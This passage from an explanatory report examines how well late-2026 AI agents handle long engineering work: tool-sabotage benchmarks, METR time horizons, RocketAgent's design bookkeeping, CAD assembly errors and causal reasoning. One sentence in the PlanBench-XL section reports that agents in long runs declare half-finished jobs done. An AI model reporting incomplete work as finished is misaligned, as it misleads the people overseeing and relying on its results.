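Those agents got an explicit verdict on their work. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how agents cope with unreliable tools. It contains 327 queries about an imaginary retail business and 1,665 software tools for answering them. An agent sees only the tools that its searches return, at most 30 per search, and has to work out which intermediate facts it needs. The shortest solution to each query takes five to nine tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77% of the queries correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 52%.

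The researchers then sabotaged some of the tools, always leaving at least one route to the answer. Some replacements returned an error message, some did a related but different job, and some returned nonsense without an error message, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. In the most severe condition, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 11%. For every model in that comparison, the nonsense did more damage than error messages or misleading tools, and agents often passed the bad value on to the next tool. An engineering agent would have a harder time still, because a simulation used outside its valid range returns a reasonable-looking number rather than obvious nonsense.

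Most failed runs started well. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, took a step that led nowhere, and never made progress again. For 78% of the useless steps in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped, but it tended to pick one it had found more recently. Prompting agents to continue after a wrong answer raised most models' accuracy by less than five percentage points.

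Liu and colleagues also report that only 3% of failures involved an agent that strayed and then made progress again, and they take this as a sign that agents rarely recover. That inference is weak, since an agent that strayed, recovered and got the answer right would not be among the failures. The unused tools are better evidence, because they show that agents often had the means to recover.

PlanBench-XL did not test Astra or any other model from the autumn of 2026, so its scores are probably out of date. The pattern of failures is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues report that long runs typically fail when the model loses track of an earlier decision, declares a half-finished job done, or drifts from the goal, and the two benchmarks provide examples of at least the last two.

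### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can handle comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR assembled over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, though it had to estimate the length of some tasks. Each model then makes six independent attempts at every task.

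The last step is to fit a curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR uses a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which amounts to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p(t) is 80%. Both horizons are in human time, so they don't measure how long a model can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

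*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has recently been closer to four months. The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Agents have therefore become much better at recovering from errors, at least where a program can report that their code has failed.

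The newest estimates are very uncertain. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR now labels any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar. This is plainly right for engineering, since nobody would accept a bridge with a 50% chance of failure. METR replies that the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time, follows a very similar trend, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

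### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The relation between the 50% and 80% horizons contains some information about how agents fail. The simplest theory is that an agent has a fixed chance of going wrong in each hour's worth of human work. Its success rate would then halve with every additional h hours:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If a model fails at a constant rate during a task, its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) should be log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours 9 minutes. The actual ratio is at most 0.19, so the theory overestimates how often the model succeeds on short tasks.

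OpenAI's figures for its own research work suggest that assuming a constant failure rate underestimates how often agents complete long tasks. According to *Research acceleration*, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and 46% would fall to 21%.

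A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a director, the tasks an agent always fails matter more than the average, because more attempts don't help and a single essential task of that kind can stop the whole project, however short the task is.

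The length of task a model can complete with high reliability also depends on the shape of the curve. With a constant failure rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete tasks of about 14 minutes 99% of the time. If the logistic curve through Mythos Preview's two horizons held for tasks that short, the length would be about 4 minutes. Nobody has measured this, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the horizon shrinks when a project can tolerate few failures.

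### Evidence from late 2026

In November 2026, METR extended its tests with far longer tasks and some that have no single right answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. When METR had models design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

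Designing an evaluation is quite similar to directing a project, because the designer has to decide what to find out and what would count as an answer, without a pass/fail test to check those decisions. But this is only one kind of task, judged by one organisation, so it can't establish how well models would plan an engineering test campaign.

AI agents score lower on real work than on benchmarks. In OpenAI's data, agents failed more than half of the research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, whereas METR's chart had put one model's time horizon at 16 hours or more several months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures published by OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's tasks greatly overstate what AI does on real research, and that the gap is widening. He has a point that performance on real research is lower, but the comparison involves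 different models and tasks, and OpenAI's success rates are estimates. OpenAI's data also show rapid improvement, with success on the two-to-four-hour tasks up from only 23% in March.

The kind of work affected success as much as its length did. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Monitoring a process and reacting to it is apparently much easier for them than setting one up.

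### From one person's task to a programme

Forecasters often extrapolate METR's trend. A post on the forum LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, calculates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year and expects this to slow in 2026 or 2027. It still treats the present rate as a sign that AI able to do most human work could be about three years away. By November 2026, some people were more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The most influential new evidence was a METR report that AI development at Anthropic had become very roughly twice as fast, mostly because of AI models, but Anthropic had redacted the most important data.

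The same calculation can be done for engineering, but the result means very little. A programme of 1,000 person-years contains about 2 million working hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes about 17 doublings, which is less than six years if each doubling takes four months and about ten years if each takes seven.

Person-years add up all the work on a project, while a horizon is the length of a single coherent task. METR explains that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a large programme is like this, with thousands of people working in parallel on jobs that take a few days or weeks. An AI system might therefore do much of the work long before its horizon reaches 2 million hours. The remaining work would be making the jobs fit together and changing them when one result undermines another, which no collection of separate tasks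 measures.

The tasks are also tidier than real work by METR's own account, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. Software can score all of them, none involves other agents, and very few involve scarce resources or penalize a mistake. Groves worked under the opposite conditions. Lee adds that people in real workplaces may not know what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

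METR gives its human testers the same short instructions as the AI, so it is comparing the AI with people who know little about the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer. A chief engineer is valuable largely for knowing things that such instructions leave out, such as why the team rejected a design two years ago. Horizons also vary between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

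The last difficulty applies only to unprecedented projects. METR normally measures a task's length by timing people who have completed it. Nobody has completed an unprecedented project, so its length can't be measured this way. Its planners can guess the length, but their guess could easily be as imprecise as the one Groves was given for how much fissile material a bomb would need.

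## Turning requirements into parts that fit together

In an engineering programme, different people design each part, and the director has to make sure the parts work together. By late 2026, AI agents could keep a changing design consistent if people had told the software which parts affect which. They were much less reliable at putting parts in the right place, even when they were only reconstructing a machine that already existed.

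### Dividing up a requirement

Someone who wants a quiet fan might set a limit of 40 decibels at the pillow. The blade and the motor both make noise, so engineers have to divide the limit between them, which they call requirements allocation. Two independent sources with levels L₁ and L₂ combine to give

L = 10 log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10))

The fan therefore stays within its limit if the blade and the motor each produce about 37 decibels. If the blade team can't get below 39, the motor has to come down to about 33, and if the blade reaches 40, it uses up the whole limit by itself. For a familiar kind of fan, earlier models show what each part can achieve. In a new product, the first allocation is partly a guess, and the director has to redo it when a team can't meet its share.

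The parts also affect each other directly, as when a housing resonates at the motor's speed. The motor and housing teams therefore need to agree on an interface that specifies the screw positions, the motor's weight and how much vibration the motor may pass to the housing. Each team can then work alone as long as the interface stays the same. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) cites empirical studies in which even minor interface changes caused disproportionate rework.

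### The design structure matrix

Engineers can use a design structure matrix to see where a change will spread. It lists the same parts down the side and along the top, and a cross means that the part in that row depends on the part in that column. This one describes a battery-powered fan:

| | Blade | Motor | Battery | Housing | Stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | – | | | × | |
| Motor | × | – | | | |
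| Battery | | × | – | | |
| Housing | × | × | × | – | |
| Stand | | | × | × | – |

Suppose the blade team chooses a wider, slower blade to reduce noise. The crosses in the blade column show that this affects the motor and the housing, since the new blade needs more torque and more room. The motor and housing columns show the next effects: a stronger motor needs a bigger battery, and a bigger housing needs a heavier stand and changes the airflow around the blade. After two steps the change has reached every part, including the blade itself. A change to the stand would not have spread, because no other part depends on it.

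The same calculation works for any number of parts. The matrix D has a 1 for each cross and a 0 everywhere else, and the column x has a 1 for each changed part and a 0 for each of the others. The non-zero entries of Dx mark the parts affected directly, and those of D²x mark the parts affected at the second step.

The cross in the top row creates a loop in the work. Without it, the team could design the parts in the order listed and never go back. If each pass has a probability p of forcing another, the expected number of passes is 1/(1 − p), which is two when p is 50% and ten when it is 90%. Spare room reduces p, because a housing with an extra centimetre can take a slightly wider blade without being redesigned. Deciding how much room to leave is harder when the product is new.

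A computer can easily follow the crosses in the matrix through thousands of parts, but someone has to enter them first. The ceiling fan maker in Henderson and Clark's example might well leave out some of the links that matter in a portable fan. The matrix would then make a harmful change look harmless.

### How RocketAgent keeps track of a design

*RocketAgent* adds this kind of bookkeeping to a language model. Its main test case is a rocket thrust chamber that burns kerosene with liquid oxygen and should produce 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram person. Before the kerosene burns, it flows through channels in the chamber wall to cool the wall, so engineers can't design the cooling, the fuel supply and the combustion separately.

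The agent that manages the plan runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At each step, it picks a task whose prerequisites are complete and runs the skill for it, while ordinary engineering programs do the physics calculations and apply the numerical limits.

The agent looks for guidance in a knowledge graph, a database of earlier designs, methods and known conflicts that records how they are related and where each came from. A query ranks earlier designs by their similarity to the present one. Thrust, chamber pressure, oxidiser and fuel each count for 20% of the score, and the type of nozzle and the need for cooling count for 10% each. For thrust and pressure, the similarity of two values a and b is

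max(0, 1 − |ln(a/b)| / ln 10)

An earlier chamber with half the thrust scores 0.70 on that item, and one with a tenth of the thrust scores zero. For an engine unlike any before it, every earlier design would score badly. The query would still return up to three designs that scored above zero, so the agent would have to recognise that they were poor guides.

In the test case, the graph returned an earlier cooling design and a warning that the most efficient propellant mixture may be hard to cool. The agent used the earlier design only as a starting point. It also rejected one apparent precedent that turned out to be the current project.

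What the project has decided so far goes into a shared design record, which holds the accepted requirements, parameters, files, evidence and decisions. If S_k is the record after step k, the next version is

S_(k+1) = C(T(S_k))

Here T is the skill that proposes a change, and C is the set of checks the proposal must pass, including human approval where the rules require it. If the proposal fails, the record stays unchanged and the failure goes into a separate log. This keeps failed experiments out of the design while still letting the agent look up what went wrong.

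When the record changes, the software follows the dependencies, much as one follows the crosses in the fan's matrix. It finds every result that relied on the old value, directly or through other results, marks them all as stale, and lists the work to repeat in the right order. Just before a simulation starts, another check rejects outdated input files, even if they are intact.

### From a failed cooling search to a selected chamber

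The thrust requirement determines how much propellant the chamber needs:

ṁ = F / (I_sp g₀)

The engine's total propellant flow is F/(g₀ I_sp), where F is the thrust, g₀ is standard gravity, and I_sp is the specific impulse, which measures how much thrust the engine gets from its propellant. The ratio of oxygen to fuel determines how much of that flow is oxygen and how much is fuel. The agent started with the ratio that gave the highest specific impulse, and a search program tried different numbers and sizes of cooling channels. None of the 74 candidates it recorded met all the limits on temperature, pressure loss, strength and manufacturing. The developers rightly point out that such a limited search does not prove that a workable design is impossible.

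Before the calculations began, the agent had proposed the operating conditions. A person had confirmed them and agreed that, if the cooling failed, the agent could use a mixture with more fuel, provided the chamber pressure stayed the same. Such a mixture burns cooler and sends more kerosene through the channels. At 1.09 parts of oxygen to one of fuel by mass, eight of 70 candidates passed. The knowledge graph's historical advice had been a ratio of 1.65, so precedent was only a rough guide even for this fairly conventional engine.

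The chosen cooling layout has 32 channels and keeps the hottest point of the wall at 725 kelvin, below the limit of 850. With the new mixture, a thrust of 500 newtons required 148 grams of oxygen and 135 grams of fuel per second. These figures became requirements for the injector, which sprays the propellants into the chamber. The agent developed one injector with four spraying elements and another with five. Each element carries less propellant when there are five, so the agent searched for the right geometry separately for each injector.

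Both designs then entered a fixed series of checks, and a design that failed one went no further.

| Check | Limit | Four elements | Five elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray angle and pressure drops: largest gap between quick prediction and flow simulation | 5% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Thrust and other combustion results: largest gap from target | 10% | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| Variation in oxygen flow among the elements | 5% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
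| Oxygen flow of the worst element: gap from average | 5% | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| Material's yield strength divided by peak stress along a line across the injector's top plate | at least 1.2 | 1.38 | not run |

The five-element design failed on its uneven oxygen flow, which left the four-element design as the final selection.

Two of the winner's results are weaker than the table suggests. Three of its ten spray-angle measurements were flagged as ambiguous, and without them the gap is 5.1% and the design would have missed the limit. The developers disclose this and keep all ten, as their procedure specified. The simulated chamber also produces only 472 newtons, while the original requirement was 500. That shortfall was acceptable because it falls within the 10% limit, which is for comparing preliminary designs.

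All of this happened in simulation, and nobody built or fired the chamber. The study does not cover ignition, combustion stability, wear over repeated firings or qualification for manufacture. Engineers have flown kerosene engines with this kind of cooling for decades. The case is good evidence that an agent can carry a change through a design whose parts are known to affect each other, but much weaker evidence that it could do so when nobody knows how the parts interact.

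### The agent's share of the work

From the request to the agent's first full report, the human sent only two messages, the request itself and the confirmation of the operating conditions. The agent did more than follow a script. A structural program had reported that a design passed, but when the agent inspected the files, it noticed that it had combined the design with a temperature profile from a different candidate. It corrected the mistake and reran the calculation. In PlanBench-XL, by contrast, agents often passed bad values on to the next tool when no error message appeared. The agent's correction is only one success in one project, though, and the developers don't report how many such mistakes it missed.

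In the later stages, the rules also required human approval for changes to the requirements, accepted models and safety limits, for computationally intensive simulations, and for the final selection. An engineer had therefore already decided to allow the change to the mixture, and the agent carried out that decision later. This was a prepared response of the kind Pich and colleagues describe, which helps only with failures that someone has foreseen.

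The developers also tested the revision system separately. They wrote down which results each change should affect, then ran three scenarios with the revision checks on and again with them off. Moving the mixture ratio from 1.09 to 1.095, a change of less than half a percent, made 24 stored items stale across 11 stages of the work. A change to a material property used only in the structural analysis affected five items across four stages. In the third scenario, someone submitted an outdated geometry file to the structural program. The system handled all three scenarios as expected with the checks on and failed all three with them off.

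These six runs tested ordinary software. The language model made no new decisions, and the runs stopped before any simulation began. They show that the bookkeeping works when the dependencies are recorded, but they couldn't test whether the agent would discover a dependency the developers had left out, which is the harder problem in a new architecture.

The developers estimate that the language model cost about 33 yuan, compared with 210 yuan for three hours of an engineer's time. The estimate excludes simulation, software licences, the development of the system and any remaining supervision. If the three-hour figure is roughly right, the agent replaced an afternoon of coordination, which is valuable but much less than a chief engineer does.

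### Interfaces that change without notice

RocketAgent's tools exchange data in formats that its developers defined in advance. Real suppliers don't always send data in a predefined format, and an ordinary script may stop working because a file has different column names. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues studied this problem at GKN Aerospace, a Swedish maker of jet-engine components, where engineers must process data about the loads on a component before they can analyse its structure.

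The DUCTILE system has an agent read a company's written procedure, inspect the incoming data and write the code needed to prepare it. The company's verified tools then do the engineering calculations. An engineer reviews the plan, supervises the work and judges the result. The test data differed in format, units, names and method from the input a script would be written for, and the agent produced correct results in all ten independent runs. Two practising engineers with different styles of supervision also used the system.

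Ten successes at one task are encouraging, but a system that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The task was also narrower than RocketAgent's, since the agent prepared an analysis and did not redesign the component. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues also worry that an agent that takes over the mundane tasks can leave engineers with the exhausting job of supervising it.

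This flexibility has a drawback in a new project. An agent that converts pounds to newtons saves trouble, but an unexpected number in a supplier's file may mean that the supplier has changed the design. The agent should then ask the supplier and perhaps reconsider the agreed interface, but a very adaptable agent might instead find a way to make the file work.

### Right shapes in the wrong places

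Early tests of models in engineering mostly avoided integration. EngDesign, a 2025 benchmark, gave models isolated design tasks from several fields and checked the answers with simulations. *BenchCAD* (2026) focuses on computer-aided design (CAD), the use of software to draw parts in three dimensions. It contains 17,900 single parts, including gears and drill bits, and about half of its part families follow industrial standards.

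BenchCAD scores a reconstructed part by dividing the volume it shares with the original by the volume the two shapes cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 0.96 when they could run code to render, measure and revise their work. *CADMAGEDDON* (Pavlov, Gavrilov and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these figures from the public leaderboard and notes that the developers reported their own models' scores.

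Its successor, BenchCAD 2.0, is harder and includes assemblies. Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo*, an article in the Italian industrial press, describes the benchmark creators' report of 12 October 2026. The main set has 100 private tasks. Models make parts from dimensioned drawings, build assemblies from parts they are given or must reconstruct, and work out the wiring of circuit boards. Software grades the answers against technical references, without using a language model as judge.

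With maximum reasoning, Astra scored 0.59, Opus 5.5 scored 0.57 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.41. Astra's model calls cost an average of $11 per task and its median time was 62 minutes, compared with $28 and 224 minutes for Opus.

Most of the part types that scored zero in assemblies (83% to 96%, depending on the model) had the right shape but were in the wrong place. In one task, Astra had to reconstruct a rotary clamp with 36 jaws. It modelled two possible positions for the jaws and submitted the wrong one, so every jaw was 22 millimetres from where it belonged, although each would have looked fine on its own.

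A circuit board with 101 components went wrong in a similar way. Astra merged the 3.3-volt supply, the 5-volt supply, the VDD supply and ground into a single connection, which would short the power supplies to ground if the board were built. The researchers observed that the models had not specifically checked for short circuits and missing connections. Such a check is simple if someone thinks of it, and an engineering office would normally require one before ordering a board.

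Assembly alone does not explain the fall from 0.96 to 0.59. Pavlov and colleagues also give leaderboard scores for one of BenchCAD 2.0's single-part tasks, in which models reconstruct a part from four pictures. Astra scored 0.58 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.59, almost the same as their overall results, so the new parts or the new scoring must also be harder. The misplaced jaws are better evidence of trouble with assembly than the drop in the average score is.

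Better tools may solve part of the problem. CADMAGEDDON uses Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. Geometry software measures the surfaces, edges and holes of a target shape, and the model chooses which features to build from them and in what order, so it seldom has to produce a dimension itself. On 23 public parts from BenchCAD 2.0, the model scored 0.933 with this system and 0.790 with general-purpose tools.

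That comparison somewhat favors CADMAGEDDON, because it kept the best of up to five attempts at each part, while the general-purpose version had two. Neither score is directly comparable with those of Astra and Opus, which worked from pictures of different parts, whereas the Qwen systems received the full three-dimensional surface. CADMAGEDDON also works only on single parts, so it cannot yet help decide where a jaw should go.

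The October scores may already be out of date. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware*, OpenAI reported on 3 November that an unnamed internal model had scored 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, compared with 0.594 for Astra. This would close about 70% of the gap between Astra and a perfect score. Diario TI adds that the available reports did not say whether anyone had independently validated the results. Outsiders can't try the model, which OpenAI hasn't released, and an average score doesn't show whether it puts parts in the right place more often or mainly draws them better.

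### Reconstructing an assembly and inventing one

Researchers have only recently started to test assembly seriously. *ASSEMCAD* (2026) notes that earlier CAD collections focused on single parts, and introduces a benchmark of 120 mechanical assemblies with written descriptions. *CADEngBench* (2026) gives models 150 pairs of bodies from real assemblies and hides how they were joined. The model must work out whether the joint is rigid, turns, slides or moves in some other way, which faces or edges meet, and where the joint sits. According to a summary on Hugging Face, a site for sharing papers and models, *CADEngBench* found that current models struggle with precise assembly and with edits that affect a part's function.

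In all these tests, an engineer has already solved the problem, and the model has to recover that solution or something close to it. An inventor has more freedom and can, for example, change the arm of a new clamp if the jaw doesn't fit it. A model that scores low on BenchCAD 2.0 might therefore still be able to design a working clamp of its own.

Making parts fit together is still harder in an invention, because the inventor has to decide where they should meet, what forces they should pass to each other and how much movement to allow. The benchmark's software could find the 22-millimetre error because it had the correct position stored. With a new clamp, someone would have to work out how the mechanism moves and notice that the jaws never reach the workpiece.

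## Causal reasoning about designs nobody has tried

Checking whether a new clamp's jaws reach the workpiece requires only geometry, but predicting whether the clamp will slip, wear or crack requires knowing what causes those failures, because nobody has used such a clamp and recorded what happened. The best models of late 2026 usually find the cause of a fault when they know how the system works or when the data already contain the answer. When they have to discover the causes by experiment, they find and correctly explain a repair less than half the time.

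### How past designs mislead

Records of past designs show which features occurred together. Predictions from these records work well for the next design if engineers keep choosing features in the same way, but can fail badly if engineers start choosing them differently.

Suppose a company wants to raise the chamber pressure in all its rocket engines. Only 4.8% of its past high-pressure engines failed, which looks reassuring. But its engineers had raised the pressure mostly where the walls were thick. At high pressure, 2% of thick-walled engines fail and 30% of thin-walled ones. Since 90% of the past high-pressure engines had thick walls, their failure rate was

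0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

Only half of all the company's engines have thick walls. If it raises the pressure in every engine and leaves the walls alone, the rate will be

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

Wall thickness is a confounder here, meaning that it affected both the pressure engineers chose and whether the engines failed. A confounder can even reverse the apparent effect. Suppose half of the past engines ran at low pressure, where 1% of thick-walled engines and 10% of thin-walled ones fail. Only a tenth of these low-pressure engines had thick walls, so 9.1% of them failed. The high-pressure engines failed about half as often because nine tenths of them had thick walls. Yet running all the engines at high pressure instead of low would raise the failure rate from 5.5% to 16%.

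A program that learned to predict failures from these records would treat high pressure as a good sign. It would predict well as long as the same engineers made the same choices, so an ordinary accuracy test would not expose the mistake.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and a random term for everything else. For wall thickness W, pressure X and failure Y, the equations are

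W = f_W(U_W)

X = f_X(W, U_X)

Y = f_Y(W, X, U_Y)

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Unlike intervening, observing that X equals x provides information about W, since a high-pressure engine in the records probably has thick walls.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the rule for computing the effect of an intervention from probabilities. Before the intervention, the probability of any combination of thickness, pressure and failure is P(w) P(x | w) P(y | w, x). The intervention deletes the middle factor, since pressure no longer depends on the walls. Adding up what remains over all thicknesses gives the adjustment formula:

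P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | x, w) P(w)

The observed failure rate has P(w | x) in place of P(w). That is the whole difference between 4.8% and 16%.

The formula needs data on the confounders. If the company's best teams chose high pressure and also welded more carefully, correcting for wall thickness alone would still give the wrong answer. The formula also needs data on every combination of pressure and wall thickness. If nobody had built a high-pressure engine with thin walls, the 30% would be missing and the formula could not supply it.

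This second gap is normal in a first-of-its-kind project, and engineers fill it with knowledge of the mechanism. The stress in a thin cylindrical wall is roughly pressure times radius divided by thickness, so doubling the pressure and halving the thickness quadruples the stress, whether or not anyone has built such an engine. But the prediction is useful only as long as stress is what breaks the wall. If the new engine also runs hotter, heat may weaken the metal first.

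A counterfactual question is about a particular case, such as whether an engine that failed would have survived with thicker walls. Suppose the random term U_Y ranks an engine's welds from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). At high pressure, a thin-walled engine fails if its welds rank below 30, and a thick-walled one fails if they rank below 2. If a thin-walled engine has failed at high pressure, its welds must rank below 30. Thick walls would have saved an engine with the same welds if those welds rank 2 or higher, and the chance of that is 28 in 30, or 93%. The method is to infer the random term from what happened, change the design, and compute the outcome again.

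The failure rates show only that the chance is between 93% and 100%, because they don't show whether the few thick-walled engines that fail would also have failed with thin walls. Accident investigators therefore need a causal model even when they have perfect data from experiments.

### What an agent's performance proves about its knowledge

Richens and Everitt showed that an agent can't make good enough decisions in enough changed environments without causal knowledge. The example of a rocket engine inspector can illustrate how the proof works. The inspector earns 1 point for approving a sound engine, loses 9 for approving one that fails, and earns nothing for rejecting an engine. If a share f of engines fail, an approval is worth 1 − 10f points on average, so a perfect inspector approves when f is below 10%.

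Now someone sets every engine to high pressure, gives thick walls to a randomly chosen share q, and tells the inspector about both changes. The failure rate is 2% × q + 30% × (1 − q), which is below 10% when q is above about 71%. An observer who sees the inspector switch from rejecting to approving at 71% learns something about the failure rates without watching any engine fail. According to the theorem, enough of these switching points determine the entire causal network behind the outcome in almost all environments. An agent that always decides correctly must therefore contain that information in some form. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the observer can still recover an approximate network, which may lack the weaker links.

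The theorem applies only to an agent that decides well after changes to every variable in the environment, including mixtures of such changes. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. That assumption fits an agent that inspects a project but not one that directs it, because a director's decisions determine what gets built. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to such decisions.

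Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that do act on their environment. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal of up to n successive steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

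√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent pairs of goals and inferring from its first move which one is more likely to succeed. If n is 101 and δ is 10%, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points for an event with a 50% probability and 2.1 points for an event with a 2% probability. The theorem is therefore consistent with an agent that treats the 2% event as impossible. This is a serious gap for engineers, who worry most about rare failures.

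The assumptions are also far from engineering practice. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its probabilities must not change over time. The agent must also be able to get from every state to every other, which rules out irreversible events such as explosions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion when the agent sees only part of its environment. However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without any model of its environment. They also show that an agent needs less causal knowledge to adapt to new goals than to adapt to a changed environment.

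The two theorems don't show that any current language model has an adequate causal model, because they apply only to agents that perform well enough across a required set of changes or goals. Nobody has shown that any language model does, and a benchmark tests only a small sample of that set. The theorems do imply that an agent without an accurate causal model of a new engine will make bad decisions after some changes to it, even if the agent handled older engines well.

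They also don't show how to train an agent that qualifies. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) makes a related argument that language models are trained on accounts of what happened, never on what would have happened otherwise. That seems too pessimistic, since the training text also includes physics textbooks and reports of many experiments, though it includes no experiments on a machine that nobody has built.

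### Answering causal questions

Early benchmarks put all the necessary information in the question. CLadder (2023) described a small causal system with its probabilities and asked about associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Corr2Cause (2024) listed which variables were correlated and asked whether a causal claim followed. The models of the time did little better than chance on Corr2Cause.

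*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) instead has AI models gather evidence from a simulated system, in which a hidden causal model computes the result of any measurement or intervention they request. When the question named the effect to look for, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of questions correctly with at least one harness. On harder tasks, such as listing every cause of a variable or choosing a treatment that helps the most people without harming a protected group, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94%. Models that guessed without collecting data scored between 38% and 58% on a larger set of similar tasks.

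Physical counterfactuals are harder for models to answer directly. *PhysMind* (2026) describes a system that turns a video of colliding objects into a simulation it can alter and rerun. The system beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 19 percentage points on counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened without one of the objects, but trailed it by 19 points on questions about what would happen next. Predicting the next moment often only means continuing a motion shown in the video, whereas removing an object can cause collisions that never took place. *PhysVista* (2026) also found that models are better at putting physical events in order than at predicting them or reasoning about alternatives. These results favour the usual arrangement in engineering harnesses, where the model proposes a change and a simulation computes its effect.

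### Known mechanisms and new ones

A model can answer a question about causes correctly from memory. If it attributes a motor's grinding noise to a worn bearing, it may be recalling a description of that fault from its training data. Such recall is useful for ordinary repairs but much less useful for a machine without precedent. To test causal reasoning separately from memory, researchers have to withhold or scramble the knowledge that a model could recall.

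*TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) tested AI agents on three simulated mechanical systems, including a bouncing ball. In some runs, one physical property, such as gravity or the ball's bounciness, changed partway through. The agent received measurements of the motion and had to work out which property had changed, if any. GPT-5.5 was right 93% of the time when the measurements had little noise and 83% when they had four times as much.

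The researchers then removed the description of the system and the names of the measurements and possible causes. The agent still had three labelled examples of each kind of change, but its accuracy on the noisy data fell from 83% to 51%. Random guessing would have scored 19%, so GPT-5.5 could infer quite a lot from the data alone. The description helped far more than the examples, which did not help when the agent also had the description. The test used only 150 samples per condition and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the drop.

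Another approach is to test models under invented laws of nature. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes imaginary worlds in everyday language and checks whether a model reasons from the altered rules or falls back on real physics. The designers of a new machine face a milder version of this problem. The laws are familiar, but nobody knows which of them will dominate.

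### Competing explanations of a fault

Engineers use causal reasoning most visibly when they diagnose a fault. They list the possible causes, look for evidence that would distinguish them, and revise their opinion when it arrives. Suppose a prototype cracks, and the team thinks there is an 80% chance that the weld was bad and a 20% chance that the concept is. It builds another with a flawless weld. If the first weld was to blame, the new prototype has a 5% chance of cracking, and if the concept is at fault, the chance is 90%. The new prototype cracks. The probability that the concept is at fault is now

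(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 82%

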